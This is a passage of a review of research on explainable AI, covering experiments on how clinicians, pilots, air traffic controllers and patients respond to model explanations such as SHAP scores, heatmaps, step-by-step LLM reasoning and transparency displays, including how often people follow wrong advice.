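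A doctor's specialty and experience do little to predict which explanations that doctor will find useful. Bergomi and colleagues paired each infectious-disease doctor with an emergency doctor of similar experience and had both rate the same cases. No pair reached even moderate agreement on how understandable or useful the explanations were.

Clinicians also say that the need for explanations depends on experience. Two of the Australian interviewees thought junior staff need explanations more, and Rahman and colleagues expect the need to shrink as people get used to a tool. However, an experiment on blood transfusion found that senior doctors can be the most responsive to explanations.

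### An experiment on accepting advice

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports that experiment, in which 63 surgeons and physicians decided on blood products for patients about to have surgery. They made each decision before and after seeing a model's advice. The advice was either the model's result alone, the result with SHAP scores, or the result with SHAP scores and an interpretation in clinical terms. The table gives the average weight of advice, which is higher when doctors moved closer to the model's answer.

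| Doctors | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (senior doctors) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Emergency departments | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Senior doctors were the most sceptical of results given without an explanation, and the explanations influenced them the most. The explanations had little effect on doctors in surgical departments, and the differences for them and for fellows were not significant.

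The study measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, none of which shows whether the doctors ordered the right amount of blood. Doctors found SHAP scores more persuasive with a clinical interpretation attached. A hospital would also need to know whether the same wording makes doctors accept bad advice, but it cannot learn that from this experiment.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* did not find even this persuasive effect in an experiment with 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor prescribed doses of two drugs for 16 patients. For some patients they saw an AI recommendation, and for others they saw a recommendation with a simple explanation of which features mattered. The recommendation strongly influenced their doses, but adding the explanation did not increase its influence. The doctors' opinions of how useful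 the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations had changed their prescriptions.

The two experiments differ in their drugs, doctors and explanations, so it is hard to say why feature scores made a difference in only one of them.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The best-known recent result in favour of explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), which measured whether diagnoses were correct. The study randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. They all diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans, and typed their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

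One group worked without support. The others received advice from GPT-4, a large language model that newer models have since surpassed. The advice was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice. For the ranked list, the table treats only the top diagnosis as the advice. Where the table gives a range, the figure depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was itself correct.

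| Support | Advice was right | Gain in accuracy over no support | Radiologists followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a bare diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). This is the comparison that matters for explanations, but it is much less certain than the 12.2-point difference. The 7.2-point difference was no longer significant at the 5% level after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and similar characteristics.

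The groups also received advice of different quality. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. One more correct diagnosis could raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to 5 points, if it moved all of them from a wrong answer to the right one. Much of the 7.2 points could therefore come from better answers rather than from the reasoning shown with them.

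Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. But when they kept only the patients for whom all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. As they note, this excludes the patients for whom the support made the biggest difference, although some formats were right and others wrong for those patients, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer.

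The researchers believe the reasoning helped radiologists notice GPT-4's mistakes. Their figures support this only in part, because radiologists followed wrong advice less often with the reasoning than with the ranked list, but about as often as with the diagnosis alone.

Faulty explanations do not seem to have deterred the radiologists. They followed GPT-4's correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the explanation was faulty, compared with 90.8% when it was sound. Perhaps they recognised the diagnosis as soon as they read its name and could check it against the scan themselves, in which case the diagnosis influenced them more than the explanation did.

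The ranked list shows a risk of designing explanations to match clinical habits. Doctors learn to consider several possible diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. Yet the radiologists who received such a list usually followed its top diagnosis even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. The radiologists' ratings did not reveal the problem, since they rated the three kinds of support about equally helpful.

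### Small gains in dermatology and neurosurgery

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. In the first phase, they saw the model's diagnosis. In the second, they saw the same images and diagnoses with an explanation that named the characteristics the model had detected and marked where they were. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%.

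A gain of 2.8 points over 16 images is roughly half an image per dermatologist. 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The average gain was statistically significant (p = 0.013), but this split is weaker evidence of a benefit. If each of the 54 who changed had been equally likely to improve or get worse, a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time. The effect of explanations also varied between clinicians in Nicolson and colleagues' ultrasound study.

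The order of the phases is a bigger problem. Everyone saw the explanations on a second look at the same images, and people can improve on a second look without any help. A comparison group that saw the plain diagnosis twice would have shown how much of the gain came from the second look alone.

In the eye-tracking part of the study, dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the model or when the lesion was complex. Disagreement therefore seems to make them look more closely, as a designer would hope, but this takes effort that busy clinicians may not be able to spare.

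The explanation added even less in neurosurgery. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Jin and colleagues in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with a model's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised this to 88.5%, but the difference was not significant and amounts to one extra correct scan for every five surgeons. Here too, the surgeons saw the heatmap last, so the extra look at the scan may have contributed to the gain. When the heatmap led surgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong.

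Both experiments rightly compare a prediction plus an explanation with the prediction alone. Comparing a model plus explanation with no model would have made the neurosurgeons' heatmap appear to add 6 points, when the prediction alone added 5.2 of those points.

### When the advice is wrong

The usual safety argument for explanations is that a doctor who sees a bad reason will reject a bad recommendation. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tested this in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, using a simulated intensive care unit with a mannequin as the patient. Nineteen doctors wore eye-tracking glasses. A nurse asked each doctor how much fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give over the next hour. After answering, the doctors saw a recommendation on a large screen, surrounded by four kinds of explanation, and could change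 their answers. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made some of them dangerous.

The doctors looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 for safe advice. Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation. Each explanation received about 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. This difference was not significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real one. The doctors do not seem to have turned to the explanations to work out what was wrong.

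Reading the explanations could not have revealed the unsafe advice, because each of the four explanations for a given patient was the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe. A fairer test would show the explanation that a real model produces when it makes a real mistake.

The doctors' final doses suggest that they recognised some of the unsafe advice. On average, their vasopressor doses differed from unsafe advice by 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and from safe advice by only 0.04. But their fluid doses differed about as much from safe advice (171 ml per hour) as from unsafe advice (155 ml per hour).

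Doctors were much less critical in the COVID-19 study. Bergomi and colleagues chose wrong predictions for half of the cases, and the ten doctors knew some would be wrong. They still agreed with 86% of all predictions. They gave 100 verdicts, so even if they agreed with all 50 correct predictions, they must also have agreed with at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%. The three doctors who were familiar with AI agreed less often than the rest, between 70% and 80% of the time.

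This figure is worrying, but the explanations may not have caused it. Nobody saw the predictions without explanations, so the figure has no baseline. The researchers showed the correct predictions first, which may have built trust. They also counted a prediction as wrong when it differed from what the hospital had done with the patient during the pandemic, and in borderline cases the model's answer may have been defensible.

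Larger experiments have made the comparison that Bergomi and colleagues could not. In one by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, cited by Ud Din and colleagues, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce overreliance on incorrect suggestions, even though the researchers had designed these explanations by hand. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found that systematically biased models harmed clinicians' diagnoses, and that image-based explanations did not protect against this.

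These experiments give little reason to expect that doctors will notice when a model relies on one of the shortcuts described earlier, such as a ruler or a scanner's colour cast. Engineers would probably still need to remove such shortcuts before doctors use the model.

### Heatmaps, similar cases and concepts compared

Ud Din and colleagues review 51 studies in which people judged explanations of medical images. The explanations were feature attributions, mostly heatmaps, in 37 of the studies, examples in 11 and concepts in 6. The median number of participants was ten, and the reviewers rate 31 of the studies as having a high risk of bias.

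Heatmaps do worst in the more careful studies. Besides the neurosurgeons, the review describes 28 clinicians who diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed support, from a confidence score up to maps of the tumour. More detail made the explanations harder to understand and the diagnoses less accurate. In another study, 16 orthopaedists gained nothing from coloured heatmaps. A heatmap may fail because it directs attention to an area the specialist has already examined.

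Explanations based on examples, such as similar past cases and counterfactual images, have the most consistently positive results. In one study by Cabitza and colleagues, the accuracy of 16 readers rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar cases. In another, ten readers did better with evidence for and against a diagnosis than with a single prediction. Ud Din and colleagues think comparing cases makes doctors weigh alternatives, whereas doctors can look at a heatmap passively.

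That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the review's ranking implies. In the review's strongest study of examples, counterfactual images scored higher than two kinds of attribution on trust and satisfaction, but the 118 participants were not medical experts. Gains of about 2 points among 16 readers are also no larger than the dermatologists' gain from named characteristics.

The evidence on concept-based explanations is mostly about whether clinicians like them. In the largest study, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations of foetal ultrasound scans useful in about three-quarters of cases. The one informative contrast between attributions and concepts comes from prostate MRI. Ten radiologists rated attributions poorly, complaining that they marked the wrong places, and a companion study found no improvement in detecting tumours. In a separate study, seven radiologists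 scored scans more accurately with interactive explanations based on concepts. The studies used different models and designs, so the kind of explanation is only one possible reason for the difference.

Hospitals currently have stronger reasons to doubt heatmaps than to trust any particular replacement, although doctors can correct concepts more easily than heatmaps.

### Why preferences are a poor guide

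The review also counts how many studies found a benefit on each kind of outcome, among those that measured it directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Found a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians find the explanation useful in practice | 22 | 20 |
| They understand it | 33 | 25 |
| They trust the model more | 33 | 24 |
| They make better decisions | 34 | 23 |
| They avoid following wrong advice | 6 | 2 |

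Researchers find fewer benefits when they measure outcomes further removed from opinion. Even the figure for better decisions is too high, because the reviewers count the neurosurgeon study as a success although nearly all of the gain came from the prediction rather than the explanation. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect people from wrong advice, and two of those found that explanations made things worse.

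Individual clinicians are no better at judging what helps them. In the intensive-care simulation, doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how highly doctors rated each kind of explanation and how much they looked at it. The review describes 27 ophthalmologists who often overestimated how well they had understood a model's output.

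Clinicians' preferences can differ from what improves their performance because they like explanations that are quick to read and agree with what they already think. In Bergomi and colleagues' study, SHAP was the favourite overall. The two doctors who thought aloud spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each decision tree. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that the extra effort of reading a tree may encourage more critical thinking, but both doctors agreed with 90% of the predictions, so this effect was not obvious here.

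Interviews are still useful for deciding what to display, because clinicians know which facts are missing from a screen. For example, a chart without normal ranges or trends leaves out information they need for the decision. Clinicians are much less able to say whether an explanation will stop them from making a mistake, because people who follow wrong advice usually don't know that it is wrong. After using interviews to choose what to display, designers should test the display on cases where the model is wrong.

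### Evidence from routine care

Ud Din and colleagues searched for studies up to November 2025 and found no randomised trial of explanations in clinical practice. Four of the 51 studies they reviewed took place in real or nearly real clinical work. In one, 45 emergency department physicians received a model's reading of chest X-rays for COVID-19 pneumonia, with a Grad-CAM heatmap. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. In another, doctors at three centres used a model with real-time explanations to grade narrowing of the carotid artery from ultrasound video, and their diagnoses improved significantly.

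The review covers only medical images, so it would have excluded trials of explanations for sepsis alerts or drug doses. No study it included measured whether patients were better off. None followed clinicians long enough to see whether they stop reading a model's explanations, lose some of their own skill, or learn when to overrule the model.

A useful trial would need one group of doctors who see only the prediction and another who also see the explanation. It would also have to be large. If explanations add about one percentage point to accuracy, as they did for the neurosurgeons, a trial with a few dozen doctors will probably miss the effect.

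## Explanations for pilots, controllers and other operators

Pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators work on situations that keep changing, unlike a radiologist, who can look at the same scan twice. Sometimes several alarms sound at once. A pilot with a failed engine is flying away from one airport and towards another while deciding where to land. Delaying the decision also has consequences, because the aircraft keeps burning fuel.

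This leaves little time to read an explanation. In several of the experiments below, people had 30 seconds or less to respond to advice. An explanation can also go out of date. In *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), pilots in a simulated engine failure after take-off from Geneva spent several minutes securing the engine before they could consider where to land. By then the aircraft had moved so far that they had to reorient themselves.

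Operators also need to know what will happen next. A controller who lets software turn an aircraft has to know where that aircraft will be in a few minutes and how close it will come to other aircraft.

### Three levels of information

The most widely used model of what to tell an operator comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) bases the model on a theory of situation awareness, in which people notice the elements of a situation, understand what they mean together, and predict what will happen next. In this research, "transparency" means how well a display helps an operator understand an automated system's intentions, reasoning and future plans.

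Suppose a flight is an hour from Hamburg when a power cut closes the airport, and software suggests diverting to Hanover. The three levels might look like this (the times are invented):

| Level | What the operator learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's current state, goal and proposed action | Hamburg is closed. Divert to Hanover. |
| 2 | The reasoning and the constraints behind it | Hanover has a dry runway and good weather. Berlin ranks lower because its runway is slightly wet. |
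| 3 | The predicted outcome and how uncertain it is | Landing in 55 minutes with fuel for 50 more. The number of other flights diverting to Hanover is unknown. |

Only level 2 gives a reason for the suggestion. But the last item at level 3 may matter most, because every other flight bound for Hamburg also needs somewhere to land. A pilot who reads that item will probably call air traffic control before agreeing to Hanover.

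Operators do not always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and its predicted outcome may be enough. They also expect more information to lower trust in an unreliable system, which serves the goal of appropriate reliance.

Their list of possible results includes an operator rightly rejecting bad advice and then choosing another bad plan. A pilot who rejects Hanover, for example, still has to pick from all the other airports within range. This result is impossible in a choice between melanoma and benign, where rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one.

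### Experiments that varied the level

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, asked people to send unmanned vehicles on simulated missions. For each mission the software offered two plans and recommended one. The recommendation was wrong in three missions out of eight, because of outside information such as the commander's intentions. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, gives figures from which the whole pattern can be worked out:

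| Display | Accepted good advice | Rejected bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Giving reasons for the advice helped operators both accept good advice and reject bad advice. Statements of uncertainty, such as a warning that the effect of fog on a vehicle's speed was unknown, mainly helped them reject bad advice. Neither increased workload or response time.

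Other early studies were less favourable to long explanations. In one that Bhaskara reviews, Wright and colleagues had people guide a convoy while software recommended route changes. People accepted fewer bad recommendations when the software gave a reason, such as dense fog. When it also gave the time of the fog report, most of that benefit disappeared. The time was relevant, but people may not have known how to use it.

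Researchers in Australia have since run a series of similar experiments. In the task described in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), students choose between two vehicles by comparing their travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, after allowing for conditions such as rain. Software recommends one of them. The basic display shows how heavily the software weighs each factor, and the fuller display adds graphs of how it calculated each score.

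Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of these experiments and found that the fuller display helped people accept good advice but not reject bad advice. It also sped up correct decisions, reduced perceived workload, raised trust and made people more inclined to agree with the software.

People caught no more mistakes with the fuller display than with the basic one, even though the fuller display revealed them. If the software had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its graph. A careful reader could have found the mistake from this display, but not from the explanations in the intensive-care simulation.

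Mercado and colleagues' participants may have done better because their software was wrong 38% of the time, compared with 20% in Tatasciore and colleagues' two new experiments, so they had more reason to check it. The uncertainty statements may also have shown them what to check, whereas people given the graphs had to find the error themselves.

### Confidence, time pressure and choice

If people don't know when to check the software's recommendations, it could show how likely each one is to be right. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested this with 131 students. For about half of them, the software labelled each recommendation "highly confident" (a 90% chance of being right) or "somewhat confident" (60%).

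The labels changed what people did without improving their overall accuracy. When the software was only somewhat confident, people rejected more of its advice, both good and bad, took longer and reported a higher workload. The fuller display made people better at telling good advice from bad, mainly because they accepted more of the good advice. It did not change how the labels affected their decisions.

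Pilots benefited from similar information in a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which a decision aid advised them about ice on the aircraft. Those who saw the aid's current confidence were less likely to follow it when it was wrong. But the aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting all of it was a good strategy, and some pilots did so. If such advice were right 60% of the time, it would still be worth following unless the operator could see a specific problem with it. A confidence label therefore helps most when low confidence means the advice is probably wrong.

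Time pressure is harder to offset. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, students had 25 or 12 seconds to decide. The shorter limit made them less accurate and raised their workload. A more transparent display improved accuracy but did not reduce the harm from the shorter limit.

Designers might let operators call up details only when they want them. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 161 students in total. The students asked for the fuller display on 39% of missions in one experiment and 43% in the other, and about a fifth never asked for it. In the experiment that measured difficulty, they tended to ask for it on missions they found hard, but having the choice did not make them more accurate than either fixed display.

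Another option is to explain the system before the shift starts. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, studied students steering a simulated ship away from a collision. The students had eight seconds to act on advice from a decision aid that was right about 87% of the time. In an earlier study, people had followed a similar aid only 71% of the time, often because its advice broke the rule of passing behind the other ship. When Pharmer and colleagues told their participants beforehand that the aid took this rule into account, they followed the advice more often and kept a safer distance.

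That result does not isolate the effect of the explanation, because Pharmer and colleagues had also changed the aid to take the rule into account, and they compared their results with those of a separate, earlier experiment. Still, an explanation given in training takes no time during an emergency and can cover the system's general limits, though it cannot alert an operator when the system misses something in the current situation. In Pharmer and colleagues' second experiment, a confidence rating beside each recommendation brought no benefit.

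Meta-analyses of transparency have reached different conclusions. Pharmer and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues that found a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. An average may not mean much, because "transparency" covers everything from a sentence in the training material to a live graph.

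Most participants in the experiments above were also students. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites studies of experts in more realistic settings, including nuclear plant control and ship navigation, which have generally found better performance with more transparent systems. These experts may read a display differently because they know which omissions are dangerous.

### Advice in a controller's own style

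Air traffic controllers often solve the same problem in different ways. If two aircraft are on course to collide, one controller may turn the first aircraft slightly, while another may turn the second and leave a much wider gap. The MAHALO project, funded by a European air traffic research programme, tested whether controllers respond better to advice that resembles their own solutions, and whether explanations matter more when the advice is unfamiliar.

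In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and could analyse the results from 32. The controllers first solved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. Weeks later they received advice from three sources. One matched the controller's own style, one matched the group's, and one came from a program that looked for the best solution without using any controller's data.

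Each kind of advice came with three levels of explanation. The simplest display showed the proposed heading as a line. The next added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and the fullest also described the solution in words, including how far apart the aircraft should pass. Controllers could accept the advice or change it.

The next table shows how many nautical miles, on average, controllers deviated from the separation the software had advised. Both rows use the same conflict between two aircraft.

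| Country | Own style | Group style | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.62 | 1.52 | 0.54 |
| Sweden | 0.70 | 1.45 | 2.02 |

The Swedish controllers made the smallest changes to advice in their own style, as the researchers had hoped, although no two averages in that row differed significantly. The Italian controllers made the smallest changes to the optimised advice and agreed with it more.

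The "optimised" advice differed between the two countries. For this conflict, it aimed to keep the aircraft 6.6 nautical miles apart in Italy and 10.7 in Sweden, because the researchers had given the program different options. The personal advice was unreliable too. Each controller had supplied too few examples to train a model, so the researchers built the personal models by hand from patterns in the controller's solutions. Most controllers had also solved the same conflict differently from one attempt to the next, so there was no single style to copy.

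An earlier project avoided this problem by showing 16 controllers disguised replays of their own solutions. The controllers accepted these replays more often than other advice and responded to them faster. There is therefore reasonable evidence that controllers like advice in their own style, but MAHALO adds less to it than its conclusion implies.

Adding explanations had no significant overall effect on acceptance, and the trend was towards less of it. Westin and colleagues think this is because the fuller displays made the planned separation easier to see, so controllers who preferred a different distance noticed the difference and changed the advice. In one Italian conflict with the fullest display, controllers whose usual separation was close to the optimised one typically changed nothing, while those who usually kept a different distance typically changed the separation by 2.57 nautical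 miles.

That account is plausible but has only modest support. The researchers compared the two groups of controllers on seven measures, with three displays and four sets of scenarios, making 84 comparisons in total. Eleven were statistically significant, compared with about four expected by chance, and one of the eleven went in the opposite direction.

The study also measured whether controllers accepted the advice, not whether accepting it made traffic safer. Advice in a controller's own style might include that controller's bad habits, and the controller could find those mistakes the hardest to notice because they look familiar.

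### Helping pilots before the emergency

Zhang and colleagues question whether software should start with a recommendation, because they worry that a pilot who first sees "Hanover" recommended will look for reasons to agree. Pilots normally consider their options before choosing one. Even on a quiet flight, they keep track of which nearby airports they could use if something went wrong.

The researchers built four versions of a tablet display and gave each to eight airline pilots in a flight simulator. The basic version listed nearby airports with their weather, runways, distance and remaining fuel. The second version appeared only in an emergency, when it recommended up to three airports and used yellow and red to mark criteria that an airport barely met or failed. The third never recommended an airport but showed these coloured hints throughout the flight. The fourth gave hints during normal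 flight and recommendations in an emergency.

One test was the closure of Hamburg. The software recommended Hanover without taking account of the other flights heading there, which in the real event behind the scenario had filled the airport. The researchers had told the pilots that the software used only the information in the table. They counted how many pilots chose Hanover without thinking about traffic:

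| Version | Pilots who overlooked the traffic |
|---|---|
| Basic list | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the result for recommendations alone differed significantly from the basic list (p = 0.02). Adjusting for the three comparisons would raise that figure to about 0.06. The difference between 6 of 8 and 3 of 8 could easily be chance, so the study does not show that earlier hints protect pilots from a bad recommendation. It does suggest that professionals can overlook a factor they would normally consider, even after being told that the software leaves it out. Pilots in a preparatory discussion had raised the traffic problem unprompted.

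The coloured hints could make a minor drawback look serious, even when they were faithful to the software's calculation. Berlin had a slightly wet runway, which the software marked in red. Pilots with the basic list dismissed the wet runway in a few words or did not mention it. Many of those who saw the red mark also judged the runway safe but found the colour hard to ignore, and one began to consider Hanover because of it.

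Preparation seemed to save time when the emergency matched what pilots had prepared for. In another scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic. Pilots who had seen hints beforehand and then received a recommendation decided 82 seconds faster than those who saw only the recommendation, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Many had already decided to go to Casablanca in an urgent case, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. The others had to check it from scratch. When Hamburg closed, there was no hurry, and pilots took about the same time with all four versions.

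The interviews suggest that pilots want a different kind of explanation from the one most researchers offer. Only three pilots asked why the software had recommended a particular airport, while seventeen wanted to know exactly what its figures covered, such as whether the flying time included the approach or whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Clear labels would give them this information, but a chart of feature scores would not.

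Some pilots suggested showing the recommendation only after they had made their own choice. One compared this to a captain who keeps quiet so that the first officer can give an independent opinion. This could preserve a second check on the decision, although a pilot in a hurry may not have time to make a choice and then consider the recommendation.

With only eight pilots per version, these findings are tentative and need follow-up. The software used a hand-tuned scoring formula, not a trained model. Its rankings were still hard to trace because the formula had so many criteria, but the software did not make the unpredictable errors that a neural network can.

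### What the European aviation regulator asks for

*Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, a 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), sets out the agency's expectations for systems that assist people or work alongside them. It is not legally binding. In November 2025, EASA took a formal step towards rules with NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and is meant to fit with the European Union's general AI law. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

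The concept paper separates explanations for developers and investigators from "operational explainability", which is for people who use the system at work. These users should get understandable, reliable and relevant information about how the system produced its result, in the right amount of detail and at the right time.

The company that builds the system should first decide whether each output needs an explanation. The amount of detail should depend on the task, the situation and the user's expertise. The timing should depend on how urgent the situation is and what the user needs. Users should also be able to ask for more detail. During an emergency, a system for pilots might therefore show only "Hanover" and the expected fuel on landing, and keep the full comparison of airports for a quieter moment or until the pilot asks for it.

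This fits Chen and colleagues' view that operators do not always need every level. But companies should test such a display with incorrect advice, because the students who could request more detail often did not, and they caught no more of the software's mistakes.

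## Explanations for people affected by a decision, and what the law requires

Doctors and pilots can use an explanation to decide whether to accept a model's advice. Patients, loan applicants and benefits claimants usually hear about the prediction after someone else has acted on it. They need to know what the decision means for them, what could change it, what to do next and how to contest it. They may learn none of this from a list of the inputs that influenced the model.

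Suppose a benefits office stops someone's payments because a model found that their declared income did not match a tax record. A developer would want to know how much the mismatch contributed to the result. The claimant needs to know which record the office used, because it may belong to someone else with the same name, and the claimant may be the only person who can spot such a mistake. They also need to know how long they have to appeal.

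The factors that could change an outcome depend on the decision. A loan applicant can pay off a debt and apply again, but a patient can't change whether a tumour is already there, so it is more useful to tell the patient which test would show whether they have one.

### The same prediction for a doctor and a patient

QCancer is an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from their symptoms and risk factors. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of its predictions for fictitious patients. One patient, Joyce Acorn, is 65, smokes 20 cigarettes a day, has had indigestion for a month, finds it hard to swallow and has lost her appetite. QCancer estimates her risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer at 31.9%, above the 3% at which British guidelines advise referral.

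The GP's column below uses figures from the study. Joyce's column is an untested illustration of what a patient version could say.

| | For the GP | For Joyce |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer 31.9% (referral threshold 3%) | About 32 in 100 people with answers like yours have cancer of the gullet or stomach, and 68 do not. This is not a diagnosis. |
| Reasons | Difficulty swallowing +30.8 points, age +28.7, indigestion +22.1, heavy smoking +17.7, loss of appetite +11.3, BMI −2.2 | The main reason is that you find it hard to swallow. Your age, indigestion, smoking and loss of appetite also matter. |
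| Next step | Left to the GP | You need an urgent camera test. Ring this number if you have not heard from the hospital by Friday. |
| Corrections | None | Tell us if any of this is wrong. You can also ask the doctor to go through it with you. |

Joyce's version leaves out the threshold and the individual scores. It also leaves out her BMI, because she might take the minus sign as a reason not to lose weight. It turns the percentage into a number of people and replaces the medical terms with everyday words. It adds the next step, a phone number and an invitation to correct mistakes.

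The scores are easy to misread. They come from Occlusion-1, a feature attribution method that changes one feature at a time:

score = predicted risk − predicted risk with that feature at its baseline value

The baseline is a healthy 40-year-old woman who does not smoke. If Joyce could swallow normally and nothing else changed, her predicted risk would fall by 30.8 points, from 31.9% to 1.1%. But her six scores add up to about 108 points, more than three times her total risk, because her symptoms and risk factors reinforce one another in the model and each score counts that joint effect again.

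SHAP avoids this by averaging each feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, so that the scores add up to the difference between Joyce's risk and the baseline woman's. But Joyce can't learn from any single SHAP score what the prediction would be if one thing about her were different.

Rago and colleagues suggest that Occlusion-1 scores are actionable because each one describes a change that would alter the prediction. The scores need the same caution as the heart-failure counterfactuals, since an indigestion remedy could lower Joyce's predicted risk by 22 points without treating a tumour.

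### Text or charts

Rago and colleagues showed their explanations to 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw SHAP charts. Half of each group compared them with Occlusion-1 charts, and the other half with the same kind of scores written as sentences. The table gives participants' average ratings, from 0 to 10, of how well they understood the explanations.

| Group | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
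|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

For the public, the format mattered more than the method. SHAP and Occlusion-1 charts scored about the same, while text scored about a point higher than either. The public also trusted the text more than the SHAP charts (5.41 against 4.82), though not significantly more than the Occlusion-1 charts.

The students' results are less clear. They rated the text as easier to understand than the SHAP charts, but no easier than the Occlusion-1 charts, and they trusted only the Occlusion-1 charts significantly more than SHAP. The study had no text version of SHAP, because the researchers saw no way to write one that was both accurate and readable. It therefore cannot fully separate the effects of format and method.

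People understood less than their ratings imply. Rago and colleagues asked them to pick the correct meaning of the percentages from four descriptions, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The public's odds of success correspond to about 32% for SHAP and 24% for Occlusion-1. The students' success rates were about 24% for SHAP and 39% for Occlusion-1, and only the 39% was reliably better than guessing. Naming the most important feature was much easier, and about 72% of the public and 86% of the students did so correctly for at least three of their four patients.

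A patient can therefore probably use a short list of reasons in order of importance, but the percentages beside them are likely to mislead. It is less certain whether the list should be text or a chart. Rago and colleagues cite a study by Szymanski and colleagues in which lay people preferred visual explanations even though they often misread them. But lay people can also rely too much on fluent text explanations written by language models.

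### Naming a skin condition and knowing what to do

*Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* (Sayres and Liu, 2026) describes a larger study, a randomised trial of whether an AI tool helps people understand a health problem and decide what to do about it. Google researchers published the trial in *JAMA Dermatology*. It involved 2,345 Americans who had looked for information about a skin concern in the past year. Each participant judged five cases, with photographs and a medical history, as if the problem were their own.

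One group used web searches or other familiar tools. Another used a prototype that showed three to seven conditions predicted by a model, each with textbook photographs and information about symptoms and treatment. The third used the same display, but the conditions came from a panel of dermatologists, to imitate a model that always agreed with the panel. The exact figures come from Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026), except those for wrong names, which are the first column minus the second.

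| Tool | Named a condition | Named a correct one | Named a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 41.2% | 7.9% | 33% |
| Model's predictions | 62.3% | 22.8% | 39% |
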